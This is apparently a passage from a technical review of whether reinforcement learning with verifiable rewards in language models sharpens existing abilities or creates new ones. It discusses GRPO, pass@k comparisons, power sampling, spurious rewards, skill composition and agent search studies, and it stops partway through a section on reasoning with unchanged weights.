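A short program contains little of the knowledge a task requires, but it can still take a very long time to run. The rules of chess fit on a page, so a short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible game, without using a language model. A short program is therefore evidence about a model only if the task is hard to do without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues had no good way to measure the length of the shortest program that doesn't use a model. The best substitute they offer is the near-total failure of their randomly initialised models.

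The length also leaves out the work of finding the program. A 26-byte update has 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, and Morris and colleagues needed thousands of problems with known answers to find a good one. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise counts only the trained numbers in a TinyLoRA update, since everything else is fixed in advance or computed from the pretrained model. Someone who has no way to recognise good answers may be unable to draw out an ability even if a 26-byte update would do it. Whether the ability is in the model's accessible support therefore depends on the search budget as well as the size of the update.

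A long program is even harder to interpret, because a shorter one may exist that nobody has found. If Morris and colleagues had tried only supervised fine-tuning, they might have concluded that training 13 parameters could barely improve Qwen's mathematics.

We also can't tell from a short program how the ability got into the model. Qwen may need fewer trained parameters than Llama because of its design or because its pretraining data contained more problems like those in the tests. In the second case, the small update draws the ability out, but Qwen's advantage over Llama comes from its pretraining data.

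## Evidence that reinforcement learning sharpens existing abilities

An update to 13 parameters can store little new mathematics, but developers usually let reinforcement learning change every parameter in a model. Several groups have tested whether training all the parameters also works mainly by sharpening, which means raising the probability of good answers the model could already give.

### How one training step works

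Most of their experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often eight. A checker gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the algorithm compares the answer with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

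If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 2.65, so the algorithm reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare.

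If all eight answers are wrong, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and training reinforces none of the answers. The same happens when all eight are right.

Yue and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for a model to learn anything far from what it would already write. A program learning the board game Go can start from random play because it has relatively few moves to choose from. A language model has so many possible texts to choose from that it depends on its pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding, and most departures from its usual output are nonsense.

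### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with versions that another group had trained with GRPO. They gave each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem on six benchmarks. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. The same pattern appeared in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

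They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a training run of their own on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
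| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training made the model four times as likely to solve a training problem on one attempt, but it solved slightly fewer of them than the base model within 256 attempts. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. On MATH-500, however, the models trained with all six algorithms were slightly ahead at 256 attempts in the main comparison, with 96.4% to 97.4% against the base model's 96.2%.

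The trained model also solved mostly the same problems as the base model. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one the starting model had not solved.

A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it was fine-tuned on reasoning that R1 wrote, outperformed its base model by a wide margin, however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that text from a stronger model can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning makes it better at finding the ones it already has.

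### Sharpening without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, sampling a base model's outputs differently should produce much of the same gain. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using a method they call power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

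Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose a model has three possible responses. One begins with "First" and has a probability of 0.4, and the other two begin with "Let" and have probabilities of 0.3 each. Power sampling with α = 4 raises the probability of the "First" response to 0.61. Low-temperature sampling lowers it to 0.16, even though it was the most likely response, because "Let" has a combined probability of 0.6 as the opening word. Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning because a token can be likely overall even when each continuation is unlikely.

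Nobody can calculate the rescaled probabilities directly, since that would require the probability of every possible text. Karan and Du use a method called Metropolis–Hastings, which needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities. The model first writes 192 tokens. The program picks a random point in the text and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then replaces the old version with the new one with probability

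min(1, [p(new)^α × g(old)] / [p(old)^α × g(new)]),

where p is the base model's probability for the text and g is the probability that the rewriting step would produce that version from the other. The g terms correct for the fact that some versions come up more often as proposals. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another 192 tokens and the process repeats. On MATH-500 this generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. At no point does anything check whether the answer is right.

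Karan and Du compared the results with those from GRPO training on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and GPQA has hard multiple-choice science questions. Each score is the percentage of problems answered correctly, with one final answer per problem.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
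| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, power sampling gave 87% of the gain from GRPO, and a lower temperature alone gave 67%. Power sampling also kept the variety of the base model's answers, so it did better than GRPO when each model had several attempts. This is strong evidence that much of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 came from abilities the model already had. The Phi results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because GRPO barely helped that model in mathematics and made it worse at programming. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler that targets the same distribution and is 7 to 40 times faster, with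 similar accuracy.

Power sampling fell well short of reinforcement learning on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base and allowed longer answers. On the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, it scored 11.7%, compared with 9.8% for ordinary sampling, 15.0% for always taking the most likely token and 23.0% after reinforcement learning. Even on MATH-500, it gained only about 2 points, compared with 13 from reinforcement learning. Their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which probably explains part of the difference from Karan and Du's results. The sampler also worked poorly on long answers, and the share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, so a better sampler might score higher.

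Zhang and colleagues then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Starting each response with "Alright", much like the "Okay" opening for Olmo-3-7B, was enough to raise the score to 13.2%. Keeping that opening but using the base model's own most likely token where the two models differed gave a score of only 14.7%.

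The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution, but its probabilities were unreliable at a few decisive points. Power sampling shifts probability towards outputs that are already likely under the base model, while RLVR shifts it towards outputs the checker accepts. These outputs often coincide on MATH-500, but less often on AIME. The AIME results are therefore evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely outputs more likely. They are still compatible with sharpening in a broader sense, because a checker can pick out good answers that the model rarely gives.

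### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

Reinforcement learning can sometimes improve a model even when the rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding right answers raised the score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1, and rewarding every answer with a 50% chance raised it by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they cannot have taught the model any mathematics.

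In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent effect of random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far each update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times the old value, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. A token with a probability of 0.9 can reach the lower limit but not the upper one, because no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often, but clipping stops only the downward pushes, so the model tends to favor its most likely tokens even more.

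This model often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, about 65% of its responses contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to over 90%. The increase in code use can explain only part of the improvement. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised the score to 60.9%, an increase about half as large as the one observed.

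The effect also depends heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with most spurious rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, describes three competing explanations. The first is bias from clipping, and the second is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) investigates the second. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains. The third explanation is that bad rewards do less harm to a stronger model. Its supporters argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter.

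Later experiments suggest that this is not peculiar to Qwen. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of reasoning task, although that model almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that copies of OLMo-2 from pretraining and mid-training ended up with different results after being trained on the same responses with the same random rewards. The outcome therefore depends on what a model has already learned as well as on which responses happen to earn a reward.

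Correct rewards still had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The results with random rewards thus show that a large gain on an older benchmark can come entirely from elicitation, possibly of memorised answers, but they do not measure what correct rewards add on new problems.

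### How many of the crossings are real

Much of the case for sharpening rests on graphs in which the base model overtakes the trained one as the number of attempts grows. Yang points out that these graphs can mislead because estimates for neighbouring numbers of attempts reuse the same responses and tend to be wrong together. Yang therefore calculates a single margin of error for the whole curve of differences between the two models, and counts a crossing only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some number of attempts and clearly behind at a larger one.

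Yang applied this test to nine publicly available trained models, with typical length limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Yue and colleagues had used four of these models, and the curves for all four visibly crossed between 25 and 74 attempts. Only the Qwen2.5-7B crossing passed the test, and only narrowly. Testing many models makes a fluke more likely, and none of the nine passed once Yang corrected for the number of comparisons.

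The other crossings may still be real. For one pair of models, Yang estimates that a test of 1,000 problems with 256 responses each would detect a loss of the expected size only 21% of the time. Adding problems would help much more than drawing more responses to each one.

A short limit on response length hid a loss in Yang's comparison at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, but a short limit can also create a loss. On programming problems, two trained models showed no clear loss compared with their base model when the limit was about 8,000 tokens. With a limit of about 2,000 tokens, both fell behind the base model at every number of attempts up to 64. The shorter limit cut off 61% to 82% of the trained models' responses and 50% of the base model's.

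To reduce this problem, Yang tested four models on 1,060 competition problems, allowing about 32,000 tokens per response. The problems did not overlap with the training set of DeepScaleR, one of the four models. The starting models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so they were not strictly base models. The table shows each trained model's lead over its starting model in percentage points.

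| Trained model | Lead on 1 attempt | Lead within 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 |

The two crossings at the 1.5-billion-parameter size passed the statistical test, but neither model with seven billion parameters showed a statistically supported loss. Size may not explain this difference, because the models' developers also trained them differently.

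### Problems locked onto a wrong answer

Yang found that training raised the smaller models' success rates on hard problems on average, but the results were very uneven. The starting model solved 27 of the 1,060 problems exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these 27, and ProRL never solved 44%. On the rest, the typical success rate was seven times as high as before training.

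The whole loss came from problems that the starting model solved at least once and the trained model never did. DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 such problems, 3.1% of the total. Without them, neither trained model's curve crossed the starting model's. When Yang removed the 33 hardest problems that the starting model had solved, both curves still crossed it.

More than 99% of the trained models' responses to these problems ended normally with a final answer rather than being cut off at the length limit. More than half of the responses gave the same wrong answer. On one problem, ProRL answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts, when the right answer was 179/250. In some attempts, it identified the overlap that leads to the right answer but then returned to the wrong one.

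Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to nine such problems. Given the first 128 tokens, ProRL never reached the right answer, and given the first 4,096, it did so in only 17% of attempts. Training had evidently changed more than the opening of the response. GRPO can produce this result because it raises the probability of whatever the model tends to write on similar problems, and nothing counteracts this effect on a problem if the right answer never appears in its group of responses.

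Public models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the training method, so Yang also trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Four used GRPO with different group sizes or penalties, and the fifth used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. On 3,000 new problems, the base model overtook all four GRPO versions at around 200 attempts per problem, and at 4,096 attempts they still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did. The fine-tuned version solved more problems than the base model throughout, and 24 more at 4,096 attempts. The GRPO losses are small, and only one of the four crossovers passed Yang's full test. The runs were also short, with about 100 updates each. But the contrast agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation, which also trains a model on solutions it did not write.

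### Whether every gain has a price

Yinuo Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that such losses are unavoidable under certain conditions. Liu treats a model as choosing among a fixed set of solution strategies that it uses across many problems. Let w(j) be the probability of choosing strategy j before training, and f(j) the share of problems that this strategy solves on average. Idealised reinforcement learning changes the probability to

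w′(j) = w(j) × exp(τ f(j)) / Z,

where τ grows as training continues and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A strategy that works on many problems therefore takes probability from one that works on few.

For example, suppose strategy A always solves 70 of 100 problems, strategy B always solves the other 30, and neither solves any of the other's problems. A model that chooses A 60% of the time solves 54% of problems on one attempt and 99.8% within ten. If training makes it choose A 99% of the time, it nearly stops using B, so it solves 70% on one attempt but only 73% within ten.

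Liu's theorem assumes that each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, a condition called exclusive specialisation. A slightly weaker version also works. Under this assumption, any change that raises the single-attempt score must lower the success rate on at least one problem. To show that the base model overtakes the trained one given enough attempts, Liu needs a further assumption, that only strategies with below-average success can solve the problems that were hardest for the base model. Training then lowers the success rate on those problems further.

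Neither assumption always holds. In Liu's example, each of three strategies is the best at a different problem, but one is also nearly as good as the others at theirs. Shifting all the probability to this all-round strategy improves the model on two problems and leaves it unchanged on the third, so a gain need not come with a loss. Losses also need not lead to a crossing if a successful general strategy can still solve the hardest problems.

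A more basic limitation is that Liu assumes the strategies and their success rates stay fixed. Under this assumption, training can change how often the model uses each strategy, but it cannot improve strategies, combine them or create new ones. Liu concludes that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but this largely follows from the assumption. The theorem is more useful as an explanation of how sharpening can cause losses than as evidence that reinforcement learning can only sharpen.

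### Problems lost and problems gained

A crossing compares totals, so it can hide new successes. If two models have the same number of attempts at each problem, then at that number

trained model's lead = (problems gained − problems lost) / all problems.

DeepScaleR lost 33 of Yang's 1,060 problems and finished 2.0 points behind its starting model, so it must have gained 12 problems that the starting model never solved in 128 attempts. ProRL lost 33 and gained 11. With the same gains, either model would have finished ahead if it had lost only ten problems. A crossing therefore shows that the trained model lost more problems than it gained at that number of attempts, but it may still have learned to solve some new ones.

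The 12 gains do not prove that training created an ability either. A model that fails 128 times may still succeed on rare occasions, and sharpening could then make those successes common. Some losses are equally uncertain. In an earlier test with a shorter length limit, ProRL had 22 locked problems, but it solved nine of them at least once when Yang gave it several thousand attempts at each.

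## Evidence that reinforcement learning builds new abilities

Learning to combine skills is one way a model could come to solve problems that its starting model never solved, as DeepScaleR and ProRL did in Yang's tests. Suppose a model can apply rule f or rule g to a piece of text, but fails when it has to apply g to the result of f. If reinforcement learning makes it better at carrying a result from one step to the next, it may start solving problems that need both rules without having been shown a solution.

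### How small gains multiply

Long problems magnify differences in per-step reliability. If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability 0.6, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right 0.6% of the time. If training raises the probability to 0.95 per step, it gets all ten right 60% of the time. With 20 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from 0.004% to 36%. In 256 attempts at the 20-step problem, the model would almost certainly fail every time before training and succeed many times afterwards.

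Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* They invented four kinds of calculation that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' pretraining data. In one, the model adds two groups of three letters, counting A as 0 through Z as 25 and returning to A after Z, so A,C,Z plus B,B,C gives B,D,B. They used GRPO to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on expressions with two to five operations.

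Of the test problems that a base model failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% in at least one of eight attempts. Its average success rate on those newly solved problems was 60%. Accuracy on a whole expression correlated with the product of the accuracies on its separate steps, with coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered.

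Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability because, in their view, a model lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. But 128 attempts are not exhaustive. In their illustration, a model gets each of five steps right with probability 0.3, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. Such a model would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time, and it would probably find a solution if given a few hundred more.

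Whether this counts as creation depends on whether the ability in question is performing each step or solving the whole problem. The model could already perform each step, so training only sharpened that ability. For the whole problem, training removed a barrier in Li and Liu's sense. Raising the success rate per step from 0.6 to 0.95 cuts the average number of attempts needed to solve the 20-step problem from about 27,000 to three, which is a new ability for anyone who can't make 27,000 attempts.

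### Learning to combine skills

Multiplying the success rates can also show whether a model lacks only reliability. If it gets f and g each right 80% of the time, it should get both right about 64% of the time. A model that does far worse has trouble combining the two, and more practice on each separately may not help.

*OMEGA* (2025) tested whether models could combine math skills they had learned separately through reinforcement learning. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, which would predict about 48% on problems that need two of them. In almost all cases, they failed to carry their skills over to the combined problems.

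In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that practice in combining skills can close this gap. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of functions with uninformative names, such as func_16, that change a string of letters, for example by reversing or repeating it. The model learned the functions by training on its own correct answers, with the definitions visible. The researchers then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another, such as func_2(func_16(x), 3).

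Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy on three-function problems from near zero to about 30%, and on four-function problems to about 15%, although the model had practised neither. Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them, and rejection fine-tuning did not either. Rejection fine-tuning has the model attempt the problems and then trains it to reproduce its own correct solutions.

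Wang and colleagues, by contrast, got large gains on longer problems by training only on single steps, probably because their longer problems repeat one kind of operation, and a model that can work through an ordinary sum can already repeat steps this way. Park, Kaur and Arora warn in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse combining skills in new ways with continuing for longer. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) agrees with Yuan and colleagues that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

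The string experiment may also help explain why Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up. On problems with a single function, the gap between the models before and after reinforcement learning closed as the number of attempts grew, but on problems with three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier researchers found only sharpening because they tested tasks on which the base model already did well when given many attempts.

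The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target using each given number at most once, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of both tasks and practised combining string functions did much better on Countdown than one that had learned only the basics. However, Llama's training data almost certainly included a lot of computer code that applies one function to the output of another. Reinforcement learning may therefore have drawn out a general habit of working through nested functions from the inside outwards, even though these particular functions were new to the model.

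Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this uncertainty in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* by pretraining a model themselves on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. After this second stage, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on but then levelled off. The pretrained model occasionally solved these problems, so this is strong evidence of a large practical gain, but not of solutions that were impossible before.

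Combining known parts seems easier for models than finding a new approach. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. Its success rate on unseen combinations, such as a box that both rotates and moves, rose from near zero to 60–70%. Its success rate stayed near zero on tasks that needed a different kind of solution, such as producing a perfectly periodic path. In *OMEGA*, models' success rates also stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. These results come from particular training runs in 2025 and do not set a limit for larger models or longer runs.

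### Training for longer

Many of the runs that seemed to show only sharpening were short, at about 100 to 450 updates. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained for much longer and report that the model found strategies its base model could not reach even with extensive sampling. They used varied tasks and a KL penalty, which they periodically reset to measure distance from the current model instead of the original one.

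After each reset, the improved model becomes the new starting point, so under the reweighting formula, ideal training can multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor again. Two rounds with β = 0.1 have the same effect as one round with β = 0.05, which made a one-in-a-hundred-million answer likely in the earlier example. Long training could therefore make an answer common even if no realistic test would have found it in the base model. In practice, the model still has to produce the answer at some point during training, or become more likely to produce it by learning from other problems.

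The loss that Yang found for ProRL on competition problems doesn't necessarily contradict Liu and colleagues, who looked at a wider range of tasks. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so it may have had less to gain in competition mathematics than on other tasks.

Adding more updates to ProRL training eventually stopped helping. BroRL, a follow-up from NVIDIA, which also developed ProRL, instead samples more attempts at each problem. If a model's success rate on a problem is one in a thousand, a group of 500 attempts has a 39% chance of containing a right answer, so the algorithm can reinforce one far more often than with the usual group of eight.

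### Following the problems that a base model never solved

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked gains and losses during a single training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems. At several points, they gave the model 256 attempts at each of 976 other problems.

The base model failed every attempt at 265 of these problems. After two passes through the training set, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once, but by the end of training it solved only 38. It had also stopped solving 152 of the 711 problems the base model could solve, so it solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

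Many of the gains are weak evidence, because the model solved 43 of the 70 problems only once. If a model's success rate has not changed, a single success in two sets of 256 attempts is equally likely to fall in either set. Five successes would all fall in the later set only 3% of the time, but just three of the 70 problems had that many. Over the whole run, the model solved 68 of the 265 problems at two or more consecutive tests. This could also happen without any improvement, since a model with a steady success rate of 0.3% would solve a problem in about half of its 256-attempt tests.

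The losses are more convincing, because if training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, not 38 gains and 152 losses. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to overtraining. Once a model solves a problem in one attempt out of eight, it is practically certain to solve it within 256, so further training on that problem can no longer raise pass@256 but can still narrow the range of answers the model gives. On two of the benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised the average single-attempt score only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

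After being updated only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did on both of the harder benchmarks tested. GRPO would learn nothing from eight failed attempts, but this version penalised every wrong answer. There were no right answers to reinforce, so the training must have worked by making the model's usual mistakes less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. That looks more like uncovering rare solutions than creating new ones.

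The final method, which gives most weight to problems the model seldom solves, raised the number of AIME 2025 problems solved within 256 attempts from 16 to 19 out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the score within 256 attempts stayed within half a point of the base model's. The method still improved single-attempt scores, so its clearest benefit was preventing the usual drop in scores over many attempts.

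### Bringing hard problems within reach

If a model never produces a right answer to a problem, a teacher model can supply one. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, gave a model up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find which ones it could barely solve and which it could not solve at all. They chose ten problems of each kind, as close as possible to the limit of its ability. A teacher model wrote solutions that included self-checks and alternative approaches. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these 20 solutions, then trained it with GRPO on a larger set of suitably difficult problems. They repeated the cycle three times, remeasuring the model's abilities each time.

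Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the average score within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The five base models had failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases, counting each problem once for each model that failed it. The trained models solved 226 of these. Total failures fell to 350, so the trained models must also have failed 38 cases that the base models had solved.

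The size of the gain is uncertain because some of the starting scores look far too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts, although DeepSeek had reported 86% for it on a single attempt. Perhaps its long answers were cut off or were in a format the tests could not read. If so, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the length limit or to use the required format. The counts of unsolved problems for some individual models also disagree with their benchmark scores, though the base models' totals are close.

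Even if the whole gain is real, reinforcement learning may not have caused all of it. The main comparison does not include a model that received only the teacher's solutions. Those solutions added outside information, so the result is better evidence for the combination of teaching and reinforcement learning than for reinforcement learning alone.

### Agents that chain searches

A model that uses tools can get new information partway through an attempt. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, it may need one search to identify the director and another to look up that person. If it can search only once, extra attempts won't help much, because it has to guess the director's name before looking them up.

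For this reason, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure called pass@(k,T) in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* It is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use tools for up to T rounds. With T = 0, it equals ordinary pass@k.

They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 search questions, one by reinforcement learning and the other by fine-tuning on expert solutions built from the dataset's annotations. They then tested both copies and the original model on 100 questions of each kind, with 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching. The table shows how many questions each model solved at least once, with gains and losses relative to the original model in brackets.

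| Type of question | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 (+3, −3) | 89 (+5, −0) |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 (+5, −1) | 85 (+5, −2) |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 (+5, −1) | 73 (+3, −7) |

Zhai and colleagues emphasise the chained searches, where reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one, while fine-tuning reduced the total. With a single attempt, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 33.5%, slightly below the starting model's 36.3%, but it moved ahead after about four attempts and stayed ahead. Yue and colleagues found the reverse pattern in mathematics.

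Five gains against one loss is a small difference, however. If reinforcement learning had no effect, each of the six questions that changed would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, which would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The contrast between the two training methods is also stronger on chained searches, where the reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned one did not, and the reverse happened once.

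Zhai and colleagues define expansion as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with unlimited attempts, but 64 failed attempts cannot show that the base model would never succeed. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts would fail all 64 just over half the time.

Zhai and colleagues conclude from their analysis that reinforcement learning changed how often the model used strategies it already had. Neither the starting model nor the trained one gained much from more than two rounds of searching. The starting model also gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's successful searches, typically about 0.48 per token, compared with 0.32 for the trained model's reasoning about the results. Reinforcement learning therefore expanded what the model could do in 64 attempts, probably by sharpening. Fine-tuning replaced much of the model's variety with one expert style,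 reducing the average number of different search sequences per question from 40 to 15.

### What a model needs first

Reinforcement learning seems most likely to extend what a model can do when the model already has the component skills, still has room to improve, and can sometimes solve the training problems. The best-controlled evidence for this comes from Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained small models (100 million parameters) on artificial word problems that required two to ten arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every reasoning step was right, so lucky guesses could not inflate the scores.

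On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised the share solved in one attempt but not the share solved within 128 attempts (pass@128), as the sharpening account predicts. On longer problems, the result depended on the training data. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which it almost never solved. In the best case, pass@128 rose by 42%. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not produce such gains. Reinforcement learning can thus make a model more reliable on problems it sometimes solves and, by doing so, enable it to solve harder ones.

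Zhang and colleagues also tested how much a model must see of a new setting, such as problems about schools instead of zoos, before reinforcement learning can carry its skills over. They pretrained models on problems of every length in one setting, but only on the simplest problems in the other. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning did not carry the model's skills over to it. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there. That 1% was still about 100 million tokens, since the pretraining data contained 10 billion.

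Researchers disagree about whether a model also needs examples of how to combine its skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations helped only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, even though the model could do each part without them. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. Accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. Supervised practice in combining functions raised it to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half as much training in total. Yuan and colleagues needed no such examples, perhaps because Llama had already learned about nested functions from code.

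In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) found that models learned to combine operations in programming tasks from a handful of fine-tuning examples that had no shortcut solution. Ten times as many examples with shortcuts did not help, and reinforcement learning preserved the skill without extending it to deeper combinations. By contrast, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports that, on the string functions from Yuan and colleagues, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on worked combinations substantially improved performance on combinations the model had not seen.

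More data can sometimes help build new abilities too. Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning alone with a mixture of mid-training and reinforcement learning that used the same total compute. The mid-training used problems at the edge of the model's ability. On the hardest problems, the mixture scored 10.8% higher than reinforcement learning alone.

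## Longer reasoning and repeated attempts with unchanged weights

A model can also solve more problems without further training if users let it write out intermediate steps, keep going for longer or try again. The gains can rival those from reinforcement learning, as they did with Karan and Du's sampling method on MATH-500. Because the weights do not change, the gains cannot come from anything new in them.

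### Following a chain of swaps

Suppose Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eli start in rooms 1 to 5. A model reads a list of swaps and must say where everyone ends up.

| Swap | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben and Cal | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Ann and Dee | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
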